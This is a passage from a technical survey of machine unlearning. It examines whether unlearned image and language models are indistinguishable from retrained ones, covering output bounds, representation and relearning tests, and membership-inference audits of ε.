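The first query adds the two weights, so their errors nearly cancel and it reveals only 0.02 of the gap. The second subtracts one weight from the other and reveals 16.82. An observer who makes both queries learns as much as one who reads the weights, because the two values add up to the full gap of 16.84. A low black-box bound therefore applies only to the queries for which it was calculated.

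The second term grows with the number of dimensions. If the noise on the scrubbed model has twice the variance of the noise on the retrained one, each dimension adds 2 − ln 2 − 1, or about 0.31 nats. The total is roughly 307,000 nats for a million weights, but about 3 for one query with ten outputs. In the experiments, the black-box bound for a single query was orders of magnitude lower than the white-box bound at the same accuracy.

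Queries with images from the forget set revealed more than queries with retained or test images. Golatkar and colleagues also warn that similar outputs are not always safe. The noise in an output comes from the noise on the weights, so if an attacker finds a query whose output barely changes with the weights, that output will have very little noise, and even a tiny gap between outputs could stand out.

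The black-box formula is also not fully rigorous, because it assumes that outputs respond linearly to the noise on the weights, which is only approximately true of a real network. Both bounds include the gap to the retrained weights, so calculating them exactly requires retraining. Researchers can use them in an experiment to measure how well scrubbing works, but a company that wants to avoid retraining cannot use them as a certificate.

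The experiments were small, and the main ones used 500 training images from five classes, with 25 images to be forgotten. Scrubbed networks generally fell within the range of retrained ones on error rates and on a membership inference attack. The method needs a matrix with a row and a column for every pair of a retained image and a class. This matrix has about 5.6 million entries in these experiments, but would have 250 billion for the full CIFAR-10 training set. *Fast-NTK* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reduced the work by adjusting only a small part of the network, such as the layers that rescale activations. It reached 5,000 images and 88 million parameters, with performance comparable to retraining.

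### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Many unlearning methods train a network to do worse on the forget set but have no clear criterion for when to stop. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of missing targets. Its explicit goal is to make the network's outputs statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model's, and its method starts by predicting the retrained model's outputs.

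One way to predict a retrained model's outputs is to train many models on random subsets of the data and use regression to estimate how much each training example contributes to each output. After a deletion request, subtracting the deleted examples' contributions from the original model's outputs gives the prediction. Suppose a model favours the correct label of a photo by a margin of 4.0, and three deleted examples contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to that margin. The predicted margin of a model retrained without them is then 3.2.

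A company could return these predictions as its answers and leave the weights unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues note that this achieves unlearning only "in prediction space", since privacy may require deleting the original model. Their main method, *datamodel matching*, therefore fine-tunes the network to reproduce the predicted outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

The evaluation compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones by measuring how far apart their distributions of margins were on each image. Datamodel matching beat earlier methods and came close to full retraining. Fine-tuning on a retrained model's true outputs, instead of predictions of them, took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Retraining had to run for more than 60% of its full course to do equally well on the forget set. The largest remaining errors were on retained images,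 perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting.

These savings leave out the computation needed for the predictions, for which Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models. The company does this training only once, and an estimator that used a thousandth of the computation gave worse results that still beat earlier methods. The test is also applied to each image separately, so outputs that match one at a time may still differ jointly, as in the earlier example of the loan applications. Georgiev and colleagues' theorems cover only ridge regression and concern how fast fine-tuning converges when the retrained outputs are known exactly.

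For language models, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) filters the answers instead. The original model drafts an answer, and an unlearned model scores the same text. If the text is much less likely under the unlearned model than under the original, the system rejects the draft and writes another without the rejected content words. On TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, an attacker looking for abnormal answers did no better than against a retrained model. Answers to retained questions were still worse than a retrained model's.

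This parity is an experimental result. Without the ban on rejected words, the accepted answers would follow the original model's distribution with suspicious answers removed, which may differ from the retrained model's distribution. The method also keeps the original model in use, so it gives no protection against someone with access to the system's internals.

### Is there a proof for modern networks?

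As of December 2026, no published method appears to prove that a deep network's outputs alone are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from those of a retrained network. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists certified methods for networks, but the main ones change the weights through approximate Newton steps or noisy gradient descent. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning*, report a bound on a black-box attacker's advantage. But their attacker compares the unlearned model with the original, so the bound does not show how closely the unlearned model resembles a retrained one.

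The guarantee is easy to prove if accuracy doesn't matter. A ten-class classifier could return its predicted label 23% of the time and each of the other nine labels 8.5% of the time. If the retrained model's answers are randomised in the same way, no label is more than e times as likely under one model as under the other, so a single answer satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 0. The company wouldn't need to change the model. To use less randomness, it would have to prove that the two models' outputs are already close, and nobody seems to know how to do this for a deep network without bounding the weights.

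The nearest result comes from research on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. They then combine the models by giving every possible answer a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. A text that only one model has memorised therefore becomes very unlikely.

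For any prompt and any set of answers, the combined model's probability is provably at most 1/(1 − TV) times that of the model that never saw the work. TV is the total variation distance between the answer distributions of the two models being combined, given that prompt. Suppose each model copies a work from its own half of the training data 50% of the time, never copies the work from the other half, and the two models otherwise have the same distribution of answers. Then TV is 0.5 and the factor is 2, which corresponds to ε = 0.69. The combined model never copies either work in this example.

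The theorem applies to large generative models, but it differs from an unlearning guarantee in several ways. The reference is trained on only half the data, and the bound holds in only one direction. The theorem compares particular trained models, whereas the usual definition compares distributions over training runs. It covers one answer at a time, so a factor of 2 per answer grows to about a million over 20 answers. Nothing is deleted either, and Vyas and colleagues point out that a network could meet their standard even if its weights encoded the entire training set, as long as it never produced anything too similar to a protected work.

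## Do models that match on outputs still hold the data inside?

Models that match on outputs can still hold the data inside. In the two-weight model a·b·x, two settings of the weights gave identical outputs but relearned at different speeds, and experiments on real networks have found similar gaps. These experiments differ in how closely the outputs matched and in whether they included a retrained model. A retrained model is an essential baseline because a network that was never trained on the forget set may still compute features useful for learning it, and so learn it quickly.

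### Changing only the last layer

An image classifier consists of an *encoder*, which turns an image into a list of features, and a *head*, the last layer or few layers, which turns the features into class scores. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) removed a class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by changing only the head, which is a single layer in that model. They trained the head to copy the original model's outputs, except that the forgotten class always had a probability of zero. This took 6 seconds, compared with about three to six minutes for five published methods.

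Unlearning left the encoder unchanged, so it kept every feature it had learned from the forgotten class. The model still scored very well on the usual measures. It never assigned a forgotten image to its old class, and its test accuracy was within half a point of a retrained model's. On a membership inference attack, it came closer to the retrained model than any of the five other methods did. It came second on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are.

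The outputs did not match the retrained model's very closely, though. The attack succeeded on 2.1% of the forget set, compared with 10.6% for the retrained model, and the divergence was 0.52, where identical outputs would give 0. The method also scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found retrained networks don't do. The experiment therefore shows that a model can score well on the usual measures when its encoder is untouched, but not that such a model can match a retrained one on all outputs.

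### Measuring what the encoder retains

To test what the encoders could still do, Jeon and colleagues froze each model's encoder and trained a new, randomly initialized head on a random 2% of the full training set, or about 100 images per class. Accuracy on test images of the forgotten class was at most 41% with the retrained model's encoder and more than 82% with the encoders from three unlearning methods. The retrained encoder had never been trained on that class, so about half of the 82% is not evidence of remembered data.

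Their proposed measure, the *information difference index* (IDI), applies the same comparison to several layers. Let Z be the features that a layer computes for an image, and let Y be 1 if the image belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. The mutual information I(Z; Y) is high if the features make it easy to tell forgotten images from retained ones. To estimate it, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer, reset the later layers to random weights and train them to separate the two groups. They then add up the results over the layers and compute

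IDI = Σ [I(unlearned) − I(retrained)] / Σ [I(original) − I(retrained)]

Suppose the estimates for one layer are 0.44 for the original model, 0.32 for the retrained one and 0.41 for the unlearned one. The index is then 0.09/0.12 = 0.75, so three quarters of the excess information remains. An index of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the retrained one, 1 means that it matches the original, and a negative value means that its features separate the forget set less well than the retrained model's do.

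| Method (CIFAR-10, one class removed) | Test accuracy | Attack success on forget set | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 95.6% | 10.6% | 0 |
| Changing only the last layer | 95.2% | 2.1% | 1.00 |
| SALUN, which changes selected weights | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.94 |
| Training on random labels | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.83 |
| SCRUB, which pushes outputs away from the original's | 95.4% | 19.7% | −0.06 |
| COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method | 95.4% | 12.6% | 0.01 |

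These methods have nearly the same test accuracy, but their index values range from about 0 to 1. A test on ImageNet shows more clearly that a model can match well on outputs but poorly inside. After removing five classes, a method that fine-tunes only the last few layers had an attack success rate of 10.2%, close to the retrained model's 9.4%, but an index of 0.70.

COLA achieves a low index without retraining. It first trains the encoder to pull the retained images of each class into a tight cluster, which leaves no separate region for the forgotten class, and then fine-tunes the whole network on the retain set. But Jeon and colleagues designed COLA with this kind of measure in mind, so its low index is weaker evidence than a low score on an independent test would be.

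An index of 0 doesn't prove indistinguishability either. The formula adds up differences across layers, so an excess in one layer can cancel a shortfall in another. When the task was to forget 500 random images from each CIFAR-10 class, training on random labels gave an index of 0.08 for the features, but the outputs were plainly different, with an attack figure of 22% compared with 75% for retraining.

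### Reversible forgetting in language models

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden representations of language models before unlearning, after it and after a short period of relearning. It tests six unlearning methods on Yi-6B and three on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the results for Yi-6B after 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Each request was carried out with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

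| Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower learning rates, the model seemed to have lost most of its abilities but recovered them after brief fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues call this *reversible* forgetting. At the highest rate, the damage was permanent.

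They used several measures to compare each layer's activations with those of the original model. One is the cosine of the angle between the directions in which the activations vary most. Another, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry and close to 0 when they have little in common. Both measures stayed high in the reversible cases but fell sharply in the irreversible ones, where relearning did not fully restore them. Kernel alignment fell most in the deeper layers.

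A small change near the output can produce this pattern. For example, adding 100 to the logit of the word "the" makes the model answer "the" to nearly every prompt. Its accuracy collapses, although its hidden activations for any given input stay the same. Subtracting the 100 restores the original outputs.

The study has no retrained baseline, because retraining models of this size is expensive, and this limits what it can show about deletion. The forget set is a small part of a huge training corpus, so a model retrained without it might have representations very similar to the original model's. Similarity to the original therefore doesn't by itself show that the data remains. The models in the table also don't match a retrained model on outputs, because retraining would not reduce accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 14.4%.

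Fine-tuning on retained or even unrelated text restored the representations about as well as fine-tuning on the forget set did. Unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten documents, so the restored structure must have survived unlearning. But much of that structure probably supports general language ability, which unlearning had also suppressed, and little of it may be specific to the forgotten documents.

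### A retrained model relearns too

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forget set teaches it that data. A retrained model would also learn from this, so only a difference between the two models can count as evidence of incomplete unlearning.

Hsu and colleagues include this baseline for image classifiers. They removed 2,000 airplane images, half of the class, from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then counted the passes through the forget set that each model needed before its loss on that set came within 5% of the original model's. The figures are averages over three runs.

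| Method | Error on forget set | Test accuracy | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9.5% | 93.3% | 17.3 |
| Training up on retained images and down on forgotten ones (NegGrad+) | 14.0% | 92.0% | 1.0 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 10.7% | 90.7% | 20.7 |
| SCRUB | 12.5% | 92.7% | More than 30 |

NegGrad+ is within five points of retraining on both accuracy measures but relearns about 17 times as fast. SCRUB relearns more slowly than a retrained model, so an observer could tell the two apart, even though slow relearning may look like thorough forgetting. Noisy gradient descent comes closest to retraining, but its relearning time had a standard deviation of 14.6 passes, so three runs are weak evidence of how close it is.

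A retrained network is a sound baseline only if it was never trained on the removed data. In a smaller test by Hsu and colleagues, which removed a whole class, the "retrained" network relearned that class in a single pass. According to the paper's appendix, that network had been pretrained on all of CIFAR-10, including the removed class. In the full-size test, where the retrained network started from scratch, relearning a removed class took 12.7 passes.

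### Copying a model that never saw the data

In most of these experiments, the unlearned models differ visibly from retrained ones, so fast relearning might occur only when outputs match poorly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training models to copy a retrained model directly, which made the outputs match almost perfectly. A company could not do this without retraining first. But if matching outputs were enough to remove the data, this ideal procedure should succeed.

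Lee and colleagues' main test was to remove Korean from a language model with about 100 million parameters. The original model trained on 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and 1 billion of Korean. The retrained model, which they call an *oracle*, had the same architecture but trained only on the English. In a second test, with models of about 300 million parameters, the original learned all four arithmetic operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

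They then trained two students in each setting by *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both copied the oracle on the same data, which included Korean text or multiplication and division problems. At each position in a text, the students had to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence

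KL = Σ p(w) · ln[p(w)/q(w)]

Here p(w) is the oracle's probability that the next token is w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the oracle gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% while the student gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.02. The divergence is zero only if the probabilities are identical, and it fell close to zero for both students.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained both students and the oracle on the forget data for 500 steps. For Korean, this was about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text the original model was trained on. They repeated the training with ten learning rates and recorded the curve for each rate and the best result at each point.

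The student that started from the original weights relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student that started from random weights learned it at nearly the same speed as the oracle. The same pattern held for arithmetic and at every learning rate. Since both students had learned to match the oracle's outputs, the difference came from their starting weights.

During the copying, the language students made a full pass through the original training data, and the arithmetic students trained for 1,000 steps, as many as the original model had. Even after this much training, traces of the original training survived in one student's weights, because a student that already gives the right outputs doesn't need to change the weights that don't affect them.

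This is strong evidence that matching outputs is not enough, but the match was not exact. Small differences add up over a long text. If the divergence averaged 0.001 per token, a passage of 2,048 tokens written by the oracle would have a total divergence of about 2. If the tokens contribute roughly independently, an observer who knew both models could then tell, about 84% of the time, which one had written a passage. The match also covers only the kinds of text used for copying, and other prompts might reveal more. The random-weight student is a useful control because it was also an imperfect copy of the oracle, yet it relearned slowly.

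Another possible explanation is that the student that started from the original weights had trained for longer in total than the oracle, and longer training might help a model learn any new language. One could test this with a student that started from a model trained for just as long on English and French. If that student also learned Korean quickly, part of the effect would not be specific to the forgotten data.

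### Why the starting weights matter

Starting the student from random weights helps because it can turn an output-level guarantee for the teacher into a parameter-level guarantee for the student. Such a student is computed from the teacher's answers and some random choices. By the data-processing inequality, if the teacher's answers to all the questions used for copying are jointly (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained model's, then the student's weights are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from those of a student that copied the retrained model.

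The argument requires questions chosen independently of the forget set. Lee and colleagues' experiment doesn't meet this condition, because its copying data included Korean text. The argument also fails for a student that starts from the original weights, because the forget set can also reach the student through those weights.

In practice, nobody has a retrained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues copied ordinary unlearned models. They applied three unlearning methods and, for each one, trained a student from random weights on the unlearned model's outputs. The students relearned much more slowly than the models they had copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a retrained model.

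These teachers were easy to distinguish from a retrained model. One method, which trains the model to do worse on Korean, raised its loss on Korean from 3.5 to between 31 and 35. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 possible tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5, so this teacher was confidently wrong. The quality of the teacher also affected the results after copying. In arithmetic, the method with the weakest results had a teacher that kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The best teacher scored 80% and 1.3%.

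Training a student from random weights can cost as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. Each damaged weight is

(1 − α) · old weight + α · β · random weight

With α = 0 the student keeps the old weights, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random ones. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a random weight of 0.2 give 0.212. More damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably in the language test, but in the arithmetic test α had to be at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the UNDO model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

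A model may pass the relearning test while its weights still reveal the forget set in some other way. When β is 0, the damage only multiplies every weight by 1 − α. Anyone could reverse this before the repair begins, so no information has been lost by then. Yet Lee and colleagues found that this version can also be effective once distillation has repaired the model.

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO, with β = 0, to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on a benchmark of questions related to dangerous biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the repair was too short, as it used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining. The test shows that UNDO makes the unlearning methods it builds on more resistant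 to relearning, but it doesn't show how much of the gap to retraining remains, because there was no retrained Gemma for comparison.

### Testing facts that the relearning data does not contain

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that relearning time often lacks a reliable baseline. If a model recovers after 100 steps, the information may have been hidden, or 100 steps may have been enough to teach it again. They therefore split the forgotten facts into two groups that reveal almost nothing about each other. Knowing when one historical event happened, for example, should not help much in dating an unrelated event. They retrain the unlearned model on one group and test it only on the other. If accuracy on the second group recovers, the information was probably still in the weights after unlearning.

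One definition of removal uses mutual information. Under this definition, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the correct year were 1949. This condition concerns the weights, so a model that has only learned to give a wrong answer does not meet it.

The main experiments used the model Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One raised the loss on the facts to be forgotten, another disrupted the model's internal activations on them, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. The facts came from multiple-choice questions about historical dates, academic subjects and dangerous knowledge. For each test, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

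After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate on facts learned in pretraining as the original model was after the same retraining. These models had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material during unlearning. On historical dates, accuracy after retraining remained high even when unlearning was severe enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

The 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, so it includes correct guesses. With four choices per question, a model that knows nothing gets 25% right. If the original model scored 60%, a guessing model would have a recovery rate of 42%. An unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% would score about 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original. The conclusion still holds after this correction, but the share of knowledge recovered is less than 88%.

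Deeb and Roger had no control model that had never seen the facts learned in pretraining, so some of the recovery on those facts could come from educated guesses. They did run such a control on invented birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen these birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, not far above chance. They also made a model that was certain to contain the birthdays, by training only the first half of its layers to learn them and then only the second half to hide them. Hiding the birthdays lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge without teaching the model much.

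In the main birthday experiment, where the model learned the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing would give at least 25%, so these methods left little that the test could find. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Researchers who test unlearning on fine-tuned facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on facts learned in pretraining. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the facts are gone, since a model might hide each one differently, and uncovering some would then not uncover the rest.

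### Recognising slightly altered images

Sometimes an observer can find traces of the forget set without opening or retraining the model. Hsu and colleagues made small random changes to forgotten images and compared how often unlearned and retrained classifiers still recognised them. They define *residual knowledge* as the ratio

probability that the unlearned model gives the correct label / probability that the retrained model does

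They estimated the ratio from 100 altered copies of each image. If the unlearned model recognises 90 copies and the retrained model recognises 75, the ratio is 1.2. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of forgotten images showed residual knowledge when the changes were about 0.03 in size, or 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Further training on only the retain set left the ratio almost as high as in the original model, and so did fine-tuning only the last layers. The effect also appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

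This is a difference in outputs, so a guarantee on all outputs jointly would cover it. Hsu and colleagues compare each unlearned model with a retrained model, whose own ratio is always 1 because the formula divides its probability by itself. A second retrained model would not score exactly 1 on every image, since separate retraining runs also produce different probabilities. The 7% would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for one retrained model compared with another.

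The models can also disagree about every copy when the ratio is 1, if one recognises 50 of the 100 copies and the other recognises the remaining 50. Averaging over images can hide differences too, since ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1.

Hsu and colleagues' remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model to stop recognising altered versions of forgotten images while preserving accuracy on the retain set. It kept the average ratio near 1 for very small alterations and pushed it below 1 for larger ones. They consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable, because the model then recognises the forgotten images less often than a retrained model would. But a ratio below 1 still distinguishes the model from a retrained one, and an unusual failure to recognise altered versions of someone's photograph could also reveal that the company had removed it.

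## Do unlearning methods pass when their indistinguishability is tested?

Most methods without a certificate fail. The certified methods tested so far pass, but partly because the available tests are weak against them.

A proof can put an upper limit on ε, but a test can only put a lower limit on it. If an observer who sees only outputs can tell unlearned models from retrained ones more often than ε and δ allow, the output-level guarantee is false. The parameter-level guarantee is then false too, because it implies the output-level one. A test that finds no difference doesn't prove either guarantee, since other queries, more data or access to the weights might still reveal a difference. For example, the earlier models with (a, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) would pass every test on outputs even though their weights differ.

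Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, divide checks on unlearning into behavioural ones, which use a model's responses, and parametric ones, which use its weights or quantities derived from them. They warn that a model can pass one check and fail another, and that without a common standard a company can choose to report only the checks its model passes.

### A p-value as a score

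For language models, a common test is the forget-quality score of the TOFU benchmark. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and compare it with a model that they fine-tuned only on the others. For each question about a forgotten author, they compute the *truth ratio*:

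average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a paraphrase of the right answer

Each probability is adjusted for answer length. If the wrong answers average 0.3 and the right one has 0.6, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the model still retains the right answer.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios. For every value t, it takes the share of each model's ratios below t. Its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *TULIP* (2026) still used forget quality in September 2026, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) describes it as measuring whether the two models' behaviour is statistically indistinguishable.

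A high p-value means only that the data contain no strong evidence of a difference, perhaps because the sample is too small. If D is 0.15, the p-value is roughly 0.8 for two forgotten authors (40 questions), 0.02 for ten authors and 0.0002 for twenty. The same gap looks like near-perfect unlearning in the smallest test and clear failure in the largest. With 40 questions, p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if D is above about 0.3.

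The test also compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, whereas the definition concerns the distribution over training runs. It ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so a model could get a perfect score with the right ratios on the wrong questions. It assumes that the two samples are independent, but both come from the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is probably hard for the other, which tends to make the p-values too high.

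Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how misleading the score can be. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B unlearn two authors. The logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 would be a perfect score, but the model still repeated original answers word for word. When they computed the ratios with the original answers instead of paraphrases, the logarithm fell to −31.05. (The paper calls these base-10 logarithms, but 40 questions cannot give a p-value below about 10^−23, so they are probably natural ones.) With either base, −5.03 means p is below 0.01, so the test still rejected equality, and the rise in the p-value does not measure how much the model forgot.

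### Comparing all the answers a model might give

Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which needs no reference answers. It samples 100 answers to each question from both models and estimates

FADE = KL(retrained, unlearned) + KL(unlearned, retrained)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models' answer distributions. Two models retrained with different random seeds also differ a little, and this difference serves as the baseline. None of the five unlearning methods that Cho and colleagues tested on TOFU came close to it. With gradient ascent, the models moved further from the retrained one as unlearning went on.

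One question is about the profession of an invented author's father. A retrained model was not trained on the answer, so it can only guess. Three retrained models gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. The unlearned model that came closest gave it a probability of less than one in a million. After gradient ascent, the model just repeated the word "narratives". A model unlearned with another method replied that the subject was outside its understanding, which a retrained model would almost never do. A company might prefer such a refusal, but an observer could tell from it that someone removed the author.

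The pattern was similar for image generators that had to unlearn an artist's style. With two of the methods, a classifier failed to recognise the style in at least 98% of the new images. FADE rose from between 84 and 108 before unlearning to between 176 and 342 afterwards. For two retrained models, it was less than 2.

FADE values cannot be converted into ε. The divergence can become very large if one model almost never gives an answer that the other gives often, so a single behavior, such as refusing, can dominate the result. FADE also covers only the tested prompts and compares individual models. But the baseline of retrained models makes a large value hard to dismiss as chance.

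### Attacks fitted to each example

Membership inference tests usually measure whether an attacker can tell forgotten examples from examples that the model never saw. In many papers, the attacker applies the same rule to every example, such as labelling it "forgotten" if the model is more than 60% confident on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that such attacks make unlearning look safer than it is.

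Suppose that retrained models are typically 99% confident about a clear photo of a ship and 30% confident about a blurred one, while unlearned models are 99% and 50% confident. The rule with a 60% threshold classifies each photo the same way for both kinds of model, so it does not detect the trace left by the blurred photo. Hayes and colleagues therefore build a separate attack for each example. They measure the confidence on that example of many models that unlearned it and many that never saw it, estimate the distribution for each group, and check which distribution better fits the confidence of the model under attack.

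This attack easily distinguished many unlearned models from retrained ones, for both image classifiers and the language model PaLM 2. Some methods protected certain forgotten examples while exposing others more. Two leading methods also increased leakage for more than half of the retained examples. The people whose data remain may have reason to object to this, although an unlearning guarantee does not cover them.

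An ordinary membership attack can also mislead because it tests whether an example looks like a member of the training data, and an example that a model learned and then partly unlearned may resemble neither a member nor a non-member. *SMI* (2026) argues that this mismatch causes unavoidable errors, and instead estimates what proportion of the forget set still looks like training data. This estimate takes little computation, but it is not a bound on ε.

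At δ = 0, the per-example attack gives a lower bound on ε of ln(TPR/FPR), where TPR and FPR are the attack's true- and false-positive rates. If an attack flags 12% of unlearned models and 3% of retrained ones, ε is at least ln 4, or about 1.4. But estimating these rates precisely takes many models. With 100 of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 20% for the unlearned models and about 1% to 9% for the retrained ones. These intervals overlap, so the bound could be much lower.

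Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, report that the standard attack takes 4.8 hours of computing per example because it typically trains 512 models. Their faster version trains two models and examines how confidence varies across flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the image. It takes 88% less time, but it measures variation between copies of an image rather than between training runs. They too found that unlearning sometimes put retained examples at greater risk.

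In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) used a per-example test to judge a competition with nearly 1,200 teams. According to *When unlearning is free* (2025), the organisers tried several attacks on each forgotten example, recorded the ε implied by the most successful one, and combined these values into one score. The best entries beat earlier methods, and the ranking stayed stable when the organisers varied the test. The score is better suited to ranking methods than to providing a guarantee, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate an example's ε, while combining the values can hide the few examples that leak most.

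The choice of forget set can decide whether a method passes. Zhao and colleagues measure how strongly a model has memorised an example by the difference in its chance of getting the example right with and without training on it. A mislabelled photo might score 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and a typical one close to 0. They built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores, then checked how closely each model's accuracy matched a retrained model's. The original model, with no unlearning, matched it closely on the low-scoring set and very poorly on the high-scoring one. Most methods also did worse as memorisation increased, but two that train on wrong labels did better. Every method had more difficulty with forget sets that are hard to separate from the retained data in the network's features. Passing on an easy forget set is therefore weak evidence that a method would pass on the data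 of people with unusual records.

### Turning correct guesses into a bound on ε

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues published an audit that gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence. It works as a guessing game:

1. The auditor sets aside a pool of candidate data and divides it into m batches. All the other data form the retain set.
2. In each run, a random half of the batches joins the retain set for training, and the algorithm then unlearns that half. The model never sees the other half.
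3. The auditor queries the unlearned model and guesses which batches it once trained on. The auditor may abstain on some batches, but must label equal numbers as used and unused.
4. After several runs with new random halves, the auditor averages the number of correct guesses.

If unlearning were exact, every run would produce the same distribution of models, and half the guesses would be right on average.

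To prepare, the auditor repeats training and unlearning many times with known halves. For each example, the auditor fits one normal curve to the model's confidence when the example was unlearned and another to its confidence when the example was never used. During the game, the auditor checks which curve better fits the model's confidence on the example.

The case of six batches shows how the guesses lead to a bound. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six. As before, the unlearned models from any two choices are within 2ε of each other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the auditor labels all six correctly is at most

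e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

This limit is 5% at ε = 0, 28% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. Partly correct guesses also count. For any guess, nine of the 20 choices match it on exactly four batches, so the probability of getting exactly four labels right is at most nine times the limit. The audit combines these limits over all runs and reports the largest ε that the average score rules out. It compares unlearned models only with each other, so it works with any reference the proof uses.

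Sarmasarkar and colleagues used two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare's plays. On CIFAR-100, a small network reached about 55% accuracy, and the pool was 4,500 images. These were random images in the *uniform* split and came largely from classes absent from the retain set in the *adversarial* split. On the plays, a network learned to predict the next character, and the pool was the lines of 33 roles, cut into 400 chunks.

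| Method | Shakespeare | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 16.1 | 81.5 | 84 |
| Ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 0.17 | 79.5 | 86 |
| Alternating descent and ascent, several settings | 0.17 to 14.4 | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 |
| Newton-type step using the Hessian | 4.2 | 142.5 | 10 |
| Noisy fine-tuning (certified) | Not tested | About 0 | About 0 |

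### How to read a bound of 80

An ε of 80 covers a whole forget set of 2,250 images, and it does not mean that each image is fully exposed. For the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100, every image was its own batch, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run. By the audit's formula, a bound of 80 corresponds to about 1,990 correct guesses, or 66%. Random guessing would almost never do so well, which is why the bound is so high, but about a third of the guesses are still wrong.

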